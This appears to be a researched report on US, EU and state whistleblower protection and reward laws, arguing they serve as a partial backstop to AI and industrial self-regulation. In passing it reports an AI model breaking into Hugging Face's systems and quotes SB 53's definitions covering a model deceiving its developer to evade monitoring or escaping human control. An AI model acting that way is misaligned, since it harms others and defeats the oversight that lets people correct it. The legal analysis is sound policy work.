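# Whistleblower protection and reward laws as a backstop to corporate self-regulation in high-risk technology industries

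## How whistleblower laws, internal bounties and red teams are meant to catch danger

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Laws in the United States and the European Union forbid employers to punish certain whistleblowers, and some American programmes also pay them. Most of these laws cover breaches of existing law, and the best-known payments go to people who report financial misconduct. In industries where one failure can kill many people, such as nuclear power, aviation and artificial intelligence (AI) development, the same laws might serve as a backstop when a company's own controls fail. The aim would then be to catch dangerous projects, meaning training runs, reactor modifications or vehicle designs that put the public at serious risk if they continue.

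Under self-regulation, a company writes its own safety rules, tests its product against them and judges whether the results are good enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its policy for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as a "voluntary framework". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, lists a dozen such frameworks from AI companies, including frontier developers, which train the most powerful models. Many of the frameworks rely on if-then commitments, under which the company adds certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. In the versions listed there, the top tiers of OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks call for a halt to development. But the company decides whether a model has reached that tier, and the review found no established mechanism for validating a developer's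 decision to accept a risk before release.

There are good reasons to leave much of this to companies, which know their systems best and sometimes restrain themselves. In an assessment of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons content, and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training in 2026 after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody outside the company had to order the pause, but it came after the breach.

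### Why a company may go ahead with a danger it knows about

The most obvious reason is profit. A company keeps the revenue from a product even when much of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the incentive to spend on safety is weakest where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, even where the firm would do better to wait.

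A developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. According to one comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, market pressure will lead firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. Competition has already led Anthropic to change a safety rule. An earlier version of its policy committed the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The company dropped that pledge in 2026, and an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy's reasoning, if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with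 the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all counter the competitive pressure to take risks. According to another comment in the expert study, developers will also want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the backlash it would bring. Competition is a reason to expect that some companies will sometimes run a risk they know about, but it doesn't show that a given company is doing so.

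That last question is hard to settle from outside because developers can keep secret most of what they know about what went wrong in training and how a model did on internal tests. Many also bind their staff with non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid sharing confidential information and often include a promise not to criticise the company. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

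By late 2026, a wide gap had opened between what staff and outsiders could see. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. The fears are anonymous, and those about executives concern future decisions rather than past conduct. But because the public cannot examine the models, outsiders have no ordinary way to check either the fears or the companies' reassurances.

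### The four instruments

An anti-retaliation law forbids punishing someone for a protected report and provides a remedy if it happens. In the core case described in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an employer fires an employee for telling the authorities that it is breaking the law. The employee can then sue or complain to an agency, and may win compensation or the old job back. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the reach of such a law depends on whom it covers and which disclosures it protects. A statute may protect employees but leave out contractors or outside evaluators. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on its subject and on whether it went to an approved recipient. Many statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of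 its own safety policy may therefore have no protection, because the company may not have broken any law. Some American statutes also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even where nobody has broken a law.

Under a reward programme, the state also pays the whistleblower, usually a share of what it collects from the wrongdoer. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives the range as 10 to 30 percent at the two US agencies that police securities and commodities markets. A variant called qui tam lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. Either way, the payment depends on a penalty for a violation, so reporting a project that seems dangerous but breaks no rule earns nothing.

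An internal channel is a company's own route for raising concerns, such as a hotline, an ombudsman or a report to the board. It is fast, it exposes no trade secrets, and the people who receive the report can stop the project immediately. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that an internal report can correct a misunderstanding, or real wrongdoing, without the financial and reputational damage of public disclosure. But the recipient may be the person who approved the project, or may work for that person.

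Companies pay people to search for danger through bug bounties and red teams. In a bug bounty, a company pays people who find and privately report a flaw within a scope it has set. A red team is a group of people whom a company asks to attack or misuse its system to find weaknesses. Anthropic uses both to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions. Red teams can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, which a standard test cannot do. They also work on the company's terms, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that a company can revoke an outside tester's access when the tester finds something inconvenient.

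| | Who reports | To whom | About what | Who pays | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-retaliation law | Employees; under some statutes contractors or former staff | A public authority; under many statutes also the employer | Usually a breach of law, sometimes a serious danger | No reward; the employer compensates a person it has punished | The company, or a regulator or court with power under some other law |
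| Reward programme | Insiders, and in some programmes outsiders | The agency that runs the programme, or a court in qui tam cases | Violations that can lead to a financial penalty | The state, out of the money it collects | The company, or a regulator or court with power under some other law |
| Internal channel | Staff, sometimes contractors | Managers, an ombudsman or the board | Whatever the company agrees to hear | Usually nobody | Management or the board |
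| Bug bounty or red team | Outside researchers, contractors or in-house testers | The company's security or safety team | Flaws within the company's scope | The company | Management or the board |

The last column matters most for a project that could end in catastrophe. None of the four gives the person who reports any power to stop the work, and neither kind of law gives that power to anyone else. LawAI calls AI whistleblower laws "essentially an information-gathering authority", a description that fits whistleblower laws in general. They can get information to a regulator, but the regulator's power to ground an aircraft or stop a training run depends on other legislation, which may not exist.

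### Flaws and decisions

Suppose a company is about to open a plant that makes a toxic gas. A tester on its red team discovers that a relief valve sticks in hot weather, reports it and collects a bonus. So far the danger is a flaw in a product, and the company's own system has caught it. But fitting a new valve would take six weeks, and a rival plant opens in four. The managers read the tester's report, discuss it and open on schedule with the old valve.

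From that point the danger comes from a management decision, and a second internal report about the valve would be useless because everyone who matters in the company has read the first. The regulator, the neighbours and perhaps the board still don't know. A bounty has no category for a danger that managers know about and accept. An outside report might help if the tester has a lawful way to make it, but a statute limited to illegal conduct offers no protection if no rule requires a working valve. LawAI describes a similar case in AI, in which tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon and the company deploys it anyway.

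Real cases are rarely this clear, because managers often have to decide without knowing whether there is a flaw. Anthropic has described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. An employee who objects to a release in that zone is disputing a judgement, which is much harder to describe in a complaint than a sticking valve.

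### The chain from observation to halt

For any report to stop a dangerous project, six things have to go right, in this order.

1. Someone sees the danger. This will usually be an insider: at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases worked for the organisation at fault. In AI the danger may also arise long before release, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues, when only staff have access to the model.
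2. That person recognises it as a danger, and not as a routine defect or somebody else's department.
3. The person is willing to report. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each weighed on whistleblowers in 40 to 80 percent of Beri and Baker's cases. Protection and rewards both work mainly on this link.
4. A lawful route exists, and the person knows it. An NDA can deter a report even when no court would enforce it, as Sayidali and colleagues stress, because employees don't know that it is unenforceable.
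5. The report reaches a competent recipient, someone who can tell a grave warning from a mistaken one and can keep technical secrets safe in the meantime.
6. The recipient has the power to act, and acts in time. In the cases of continuing wrongdoing whose end date Beri and Baker could establish, the median duration was three years. A fraud investigator can still recover money after three years. A regulator who takes that long over a training run will be looking at a model several generations old.

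Because every link must hold, their probabilities multiply. If each link holds four times in five, an invented figure, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. Having many employees on a project helps with the first four links, since one report may be enough. On the same figures, a single insider gets through those four links with probability 0.8⁴, about 41 percent, and at least one of five insiders does so with probability 1 − (1 − 0.41)⁵, about 93 percent. This assumes the five act independently, which is optimistic because they have probably all signed the same NDA. But every report depends on the same last two links, so the chance of a halt can't rise above 0.8², or 64 percent, however many people come forward. Past a certain point, better rewards and stronger protection add very little if the office that receives the reports is weak.

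### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method tests the whole chain. Bommasani and colleagues argue for a broad reading of "evidence" in AI policy, including historical cases and modelling, because the field's science is immature, and the same breadth is useful here. Statutory text shows whom a law protects and for which reports, but not whether frightened people rely on it. Economic theory predicts the direction of a payment's or penalty's effect, if people respond as the model assumes. Experiments can isolate the effect of a reward or protection on reporting, but participants have far less at stake than a real career. Statistical studies and agency records cover large numbers of real reports, mostly about fraud, where investigators can count the money afterwards. Company programmes and surveys show which flaws firms find and what employees expect to happen if they speak up,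 within the limits of what firms publish and employees admit. Case histories show the order in which links in the chain worked or failed in a particular disaster or near miss. They cannot give a success rate because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge of their own sample, cases that nobody reported seldom become public.

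## What the established whistleblower statutes protect and pay for

The United States has separate whistleblower statutes for particular industries and subjects, but no general federal law for private employees who report a danger to the public. Congress wrote many of these statutes after a scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the accounting fraud at Enron, and the 2020 extension of aviation protection followed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the Labor Department, enforces 25 anti-retaliation statutes, according to its *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024). Some cover only a narrow subject, such as asbestos in schools or unsafe cargo containers.

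The table compares seven schemes, some enforced by OSHA and some by other bodies. The deadlines and remedies apply to retaliation claims, and the last column lists any payment for information.

| Statute | Covered persons | Reportable matter | Recipient | Filing deadline | Remedy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Reorganization Act, section 211 (nuclear) | Employees of plant licensees and applicants, of their contractors, and of contractors to the federal nuclear agencies | Alleged violations of nuclear safety law | Employer, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Congress | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal costs | None |
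| AIR21 (aviation) | Employees of airlines and, since 2020, aircraft manufacturers, and of their contractors and suppliers | Alleged violations of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules or other aviation safety law | Employer or federal government | 90 days | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal costs | None |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of public companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of securities rules | Supervisor or company investigator, federal agency, Congress | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages | None |
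| Dodd-Frank Act, section 21F | Anyone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Possible securities violations | SEC | Six years, or three from discovery, and never more than ten | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs | 10 to 30% of money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents; almost anyone may sue qui tam | False claims on government money | For a reward, a federal court and the Justice Department | Three years | Reinstatement, double back pay, special damages | Usually 15 to 30% of the proceeds |
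| Motor vehicle laws of 2012 (protection) and 2015 (the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act) | Employees of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers; for rewards, contractors too | Defects and breaches of vehicle safety law; for rewards, only those likely to risk death or serious injury | Employer or Transportation Department; for rewards, the department | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages | 10 to 30% of money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
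| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal employees, former employees and applicants | Breaches of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Almost anyone, unless a statute or executive order requires secrecy | None fixed | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages | None |

Two of the three schemes that pay rewards cover financial misconduct. Whistleblowers in nuclear power and aviation get no reward, even though a single failure in those industries can kill hundreds of people or contaminate a region. Aviation workers also have the shortest time to file a complaint, at 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley had the same limit until 2010, when Congress doubled it to 180 days but left the aviation limit unchanged.

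These differences in deadlines probably reflect when Congress last revisited each law's retaliation provisions more than how much it feared the danger. Someone who reports illegal air pollution under the Clean Air Act has only 30 days to complain of retaliation, but that provision dates from the 1970s, when 30 days was normal. Nuclear workers had the same deadline until 1992.

Coverage has also expanded after disasters. For its first twenty years, AIR21, enacted in 2000, protected employees of airlines and of companies doing safety-sensitive work for them. It gave no clear claim to an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer who reported a bad design. The current U.S. Code text covers holders of the certificates needed to design and build aircraft, and their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

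### How a retaliation claim works

Suppose an engineer at a nuclear plant tells her manager that colleagues signed off on pump tests nobody ran, and three weeks later the plant lays her off. The nuclear statute, in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection* section, gives her 180 days to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary must notify her employer and the NRC, and OSHA investigates on the Secretary's behalf.

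She needs a reasonable belief that the tests were missing, not proof, so the law still protects her if she made an honest mistake that a person in her position could have made. She must also show that her report was a contributing factor in the layoff, meaning that it played some part. The manager's knowledge of the report and the three-week gap will usually be enough to show this.

The burden of proof then moves to the plant, which must show "by clear and convincing evidence" that it would have laid her off anyway. A redundancy list naming her, dated a month before she spoke up, might be enough, but a poor performance rating that her manager wrote the week after she spoke up probably would not. The standard is well above the usual civil test of "more likely than not". If the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she would have lost the job anyway, the plant would win under the usual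 test but loses under this one.

Sixteen of the statutes in OSHA's chart use the contributing-factor test. Six environmental laws require the employee to show that the report was a motivating factor, which is harder to prove. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers danger to workers in almost every private business, is stricter still. Employees must show that the employer would not have acted against them without the report, and they must file within 30 days.

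The Secretary of Labor has 30 days to investigate a nuclear worker's complaint and 90 days from the complaint to issue an order. In 2005, Congress gave these workers the right to start afresh in federal court if they have no final decision after a year, which suggests that the Labor Department had been missing its deadlines. An employee with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim can go to court after 180 days. AIR21 has no such provision, so an aviation worker has to wait for the department to finish.

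Workers can get their jobs back sooner under AIR21. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it orders immediate reinstatement, which the employer's objections do not suspend. The nuclear engineer must wait until after a hearing. Since 2024, the FAA has been able to fine a company that disobeys a final order in an aviation case. A complainant who files a frivolous claim may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

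Both laws deny protection to an employee who deliberately causes a safety violation without direction from the employer. The nuclear law also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out the illegality to the employer. This allows one employee to hold up a task, but not the whole project.

A retaliation claim is about the engineer's job, so she could win her case while the pumps remain untested. Under the nuclear statute, the NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation case is pending, nor may it count a loss in that case against her warning. AIR21 requires the Labor Department to send the allegations to the FAA but has no similar rule about what the FAA must do with them.

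### Three Supreme Court cases on who has protection and where to report

Sarbanes-Oxley initially failed many of the whistleblowers who relied on it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recount two senators' complaint that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the law had been dismissed because it was read too narrowly. Many of those whistleblowers worked for private subsidiaries of public companies. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

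In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections cover employees of a public company's private contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that ran Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees of their own, so a narrow reading of the act would have protected nobody who did their work. Under the ruling, an outside accountant who finds fraud in a public company's books has some protection when reporting it. The ruling did not extend the law beyond fraud or protect employees of private companies that do no work for public ones.

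In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation section protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. He had not reported to the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which gives employees years instead of months to file and doubles their back pay.

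An insider who suspects securities fraud now has good reason to write to the SEC before telling their boss, or at least on the same day. Someone who reports only internally has just the weaker protection of Sarbanes-Oxley. This is a problem because internal reports are often the quickest way to stop wrongdoing. By contrast, Congress amended the nuclear statute in 1992 to expressly protect employees who notify only their employer.

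The SEC's award rules partly offset this problem. Taking part in a company's internal reporting system can raise an award. If a whistleblower reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats his tip as made on the date of the internal report, so he keeps his place ahead of anyone who tips the SEC in the meantime. But these rules cover only payment, and don't protect him if the company fires him the day after he reports internally.

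In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a fired employee must show that his whistleblowing contributed to the dismissal, but need not show that the employer meant to punish him for it. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew it. UBS fired him in 2012 and said it was cutting costs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court overturned the appeals court's decision.

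That matters because managers seldom write down a wish to retaliate, and some may sincerely believe they are removing a difficult colleague. The nuclear, aviation and motor vehicle laws use the same contributing-factor wording, so the reasoning should help safety whistleblowers too. But in February 2025, thirteen years after Murray lost his job, the appeals court set aside his verdict again, this time because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely.

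### What a $20 million sanction pays

Dodd-Frank pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when they volunteer original information that leads to a successful SEC action with sanctions above $1 million. If the SEC fines a company $20 million and collects all of it, the award is between $2 million and $6 million. If the company goes bankrupt after paying $8 million, the award is between $0.8 million and $2.4 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who helped investigators understand a complicated set of transactions but received no payment, because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of its order.

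Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the full 30 percent if nothing counts against him and it does not expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million. The presumption therefore covers cases that bring in up to about $16.7 million ($5 million ÷ 0.30). It does not apply to the $20 million case, where the maximum award is $6 million. As a result, a larger collection can lead to a smaller award. A whistleblower with a clean record can expect $4.8 million from a $16 million case, but in the $20 million case he gets that much only if the SEC sets his share at 24 percent or more.

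Once a case qualifies for an award, the SEC weighs several factors to set the percentage. The most important is often how much the information mattered, and continued help to investigators also counts. Taking part in the misconduct or unreasonably delaying a report lowers the percentage. The SEC cut eight awards for such delays in fiscal 2025. It may not lower a percentage merely because the resulting sum looks large. If several whistleblowers qualify, they share a single award of 10 to 30 percent.

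Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower's share of a qui tam recovery depends mainly on whether the government takes over the case. The whistleblower, called a relator, files the lawsuit under seal, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to decide. If it takes the case, the relator normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If it declines and the relator pursues the case alone, the share is 25 to 30 percent. The share can fall to 10 percent or less when the suit rests mainly on public information, and a relator who planned the fraud may get very little. The act also sets damages at three times the government's losses and adds civil penalties, so a fraud that cost the government $6 million can produce a judgment of $18 million before penalties.

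| $20 million case | Lowest usual payment | Highest usual payment |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank, all collected | $2 million | $6 million |
| Dodd-Frank, $8 million collected | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Qui tam, government takes over, all collected | $3 million | $5 million |
| Qui tam, relator proceeds alone, all collected | $5 million | $6 million |

A relator has more control than an SEC tipster, who can only hand over information and wait, but that control has limits. Brook Jackson, who had worked for Ventavia, a company that ran sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trials, sued under the False Claims Act over the trials' scientific integrity. The government at first declined to join the case. It later intervened and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy, and that litigating them would be a heavy burden. In November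 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, along with the dismissal of her retaliation claim (Willett, 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*).

The appeals court held that the government could end her suit, and it did not have to decide whether the trials were sound. This is a serious weakness in the False Claims Act as a way to expose a danger. The danger has to involve a false claim on public money, and the government can drop the case if it conflicts with official policy.

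### The constitutional challenge to qui tam

In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled the qui tam provisions unconstitutional in *Zafirov*, a case brought by a physician who accused her employer of defrauding Medicare. The judge reasoned that a relator exercises executive power on behalf of the United States and is therefore a federal officer, who must be appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause.

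A federal appeals court unanimously reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Battle Continues* (2026), the court held that an officer must occupy a continuing position, whereas a relator's role lasts for one case and nobody can inherit it. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

Courts could still strike down the provisions. The appeals court sent the case back so the Florida judge could consider two further arguments: that qui tam takes away power the Constitution vests in the president, and that it interferes with the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. In March 2026 another appeals court heard all three arguments in *Penelow*, a case against the drug company Janssen, but it had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in whether qui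 tam is constitutional, and Justice Clarence Thomas has placed it in a "constitutional Twilight Zone". But Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* suggests that an early Supreme Court hearing is less likely because appeals courts have not disagreed.

Lawmakers who want to pay for safety information do not have to wait for an answer. Under the SEC model, the government decides whether to bring a case and then pays whistleblowers for their help, so no private person exercises the power these defendants dispute.

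### Gagging contracts and trade secrets

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, and it expressly covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used the rule against a contract in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without permission from its lawyers. The SEC acted on the wording alone, without knowing of anyone the statement had silenced. This was sensible, since people silenced by an agreement don't come forward to complain about it.

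The rule applies to private companies as well as public ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over severance agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not help an engineer whose contract stops her from warning a safety regulator about a dangerous machine, unless the company had also misled investors about it.

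Nuclear workers have a comparable protection. FindLaw's *Employee protection* page reproduces an NRC regulation for uranium enrichment plants under which no employment agreement or settlement may discourage an employee from taking information to the NRC. The rules for reactors contain the same clause. It covers potential violations and "other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities", which is wider than the statute's language about alleged violations.

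Even without a contract, an employee who hands over confidential technical data may face a trade-secret claim. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity from civil and criminal liability to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as quoted by LawAI. The act also covers documents filed with a court under seal. An employer that leaves notice of the immunity out of an employee's confidentiality contract can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

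The federal immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation, which leaves a large gap. Suppose a battery maker's tests show that its cells catch fire in a situation that no safety standard covers, and an employee sends the data to a regulator. She suspects a danger but not a violation, so the immunity does not apply. A court might well refuse, on public-policy grounds, to punish her, but she would have to send the data without knowing whether it would.

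### Danger where no rule is broken

Of the seven schemes, the Whistleblower Protection Act most clearly protects reports of a danger that breaks no law. It applies to government workers, and its phrase "substantial and specific danger" is narrower than it may sound. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling a newspaper that too few officers were patrolling a parkway. In 2008 a federal appeals court explained that the test depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. Chambers eventually got her job back. But a warning about an unlikely catastrophe some years away would be strong only on severity, and the test does not guarantee that severity would outweigh the other two factors.

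The motor vehicle law of 2012 protects reports of defects as well as violations, so a mechanic can report a weak brake line without knowing whether it breaches any standard. Railway workers have similar protection when they report a hazardous safety condition, and in some circumstances they may refuse to work in one. LawAI also points to an Illinois statute that protects all employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to health or safety.

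The nuclear and aviation statutes refer to violations, but they cover more dangers than that wording suggests, because those industries have rules that turn many dangers into violations. FAA regulations forbid certifying an aircraft with any feature that makes it unsafe for its category, so an engineer who thinks a design is dangerous can usually say that it also breaks a rule. NRC regulations require companies to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, so failing to report one is itself a violation. A statute limited to violations works tolerably well in an industry with many rules, but it would protect very little in a new industry with few.

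Payment for safety information is much rarer. Of the seven schemes, only the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act is designed to pay for it, and its first award went to an engineer who reported on Hyundai and Kia. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects staff from retaliation, whistleblowers normally have to use it first to qualify for an award. They can go straight to the regulator if they reasonably fear retaliation or reasonably believe the company already knows about the problem. The second exception covers cases where managers have read a warning and decided to carry on.

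Elsewhere, whistleblowers are paid for safety information only when it is also evidence of another kind of violation. A court may give up to half of certain ship-pollution fines to the person whose information led to the conviction. A defective part can support a qui tam suit if the company sold it to the government with a false certificate. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. That sanction is large enough for a Dodd-Frank award, but the award would be for evidence that Boeing misled investors. If an engineer had persuaded the company to fix the aircraft before anyone died, the SEC would have had no penalty to collect and the engineer would have received no award.

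The motor vehicle law has the same limitation, despite its purpose. It pays awards out of penalties above $1 million, and regulators usually impose penalties that large because a company hid a defect or recalled its cars too late.

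## What the laws and bills written for AI developers protect

Until 2025 the United States had almost no safety laws written for AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for frontier developers, the European Union's AI Act has begun to apply, and members of Congress have drafted several bills. These laws and bills differ in whom they protect and for what, which is easiest to see by applying them all to the same case.

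### One dangerous model and three people who want to report it

Suppose a company in San Francisco tests its newest model and finds that it gives expert help in making a biological weapon. The executives read the results and release the model anyway. Three people want to tell the government. One is the safety researcher who ran the tests. Another is a billing software engineer who came across the results in an internal document. The third is an evaluator at an independent testing organisation who found the same thing during early access to the model.

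Suppose also that the developer has broken no American law. Its published safety policy leaves release decisions to the executives, and the developer has published an accurate summary of the tests. This is possible because the state laws for frontier developers mostly require them to publish a safety policy, follow it and tell the truth about it. The table shows whether each person has protection from reprisal by the developer, assuming they work in the place named.

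| Regime | Safety researcher | Ordinary engineer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and Labor Code section 1102.5 | Yes | No, unless the company has also broken a law | No |
| New York: general whistleblower law | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer hired the evaluator personally as a contractor |
| Illinois: general Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| European Union: AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if the release appears to breach the AI Act | Same | Same |
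| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and 2026 defence-bill amendment (proposals) | Yes, if the company appears not to have responded appropriately | Same | Only if the developer pays the evaluator personally |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No, unless the company has broken federal law | Same | Same |

The billing engineer does worst in California, where most employees of the leading American developers live.

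### California

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so on its own it would protect none of the three. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and added protection for reports of catastrophic risk. This protection applies only to a "covered employee" of a frontier developer, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include deaths or injuries after a model is stolen or its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if that raises the risk of catastrophe.

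The safety researcher fits that description. She may take her concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

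The definition clearly covers a biological weapon, but the company could still dispute the researcher's claim. The law excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. If the company argued that its model only repeats what is in textbooks, she would want test results showing that the model helped people do something that textbooks alone did not.

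She also has to estimate the size of a disaster that hasn't happened. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short. That is right if nobody else is seriously injured, but 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. The single-incident rule is a more serious limit. If a model helped ten unconnected people make poisons that each killed 20, 200 people would die, but no single incident would exceed 50 deaths. One release of a contagious pathogen could exceed the threshold, so the definition covers the most dramatic biological risk better than a series of smaller attacks.

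The engineer's position is less certain. LawAI points out that a court could read "covered employee" to include anyone who works on information security, because critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A court could also limit the phrase to the safety team. Someone who works on billing software would probably fall outside both readings.

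That leaves the engineer with section 1102.5, which protects only reports of legal violations. SB 53 created several new violations. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, misleads the public about it or leaves required test summaries out of a release report. If the company's framework had promised not to release a model with these abilities, section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported the release. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it dropped the promise before the release, the engineer would lose that protection.

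An outside evaluator has no whistleblower protection against the developer. California's whistleblower laws protect employees, although a contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that she is legally an employee. LawAI considers the omission of contractors particularly serious because developers often rely on them for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

Employees who qualify have strong remedies. SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor test and burden of proof as the nuclear law. A court can order temporary relief, such as putting the researcher back in her job, once there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, while the nuclear engineer in the earlier example has to wait for a hearing. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

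The state's penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Damages in a lawsuit could cost it much more, so deterrence depends mainly on the researcher's willingness to sue.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. In the test case, this could get the results to board members who hadn't seen them.

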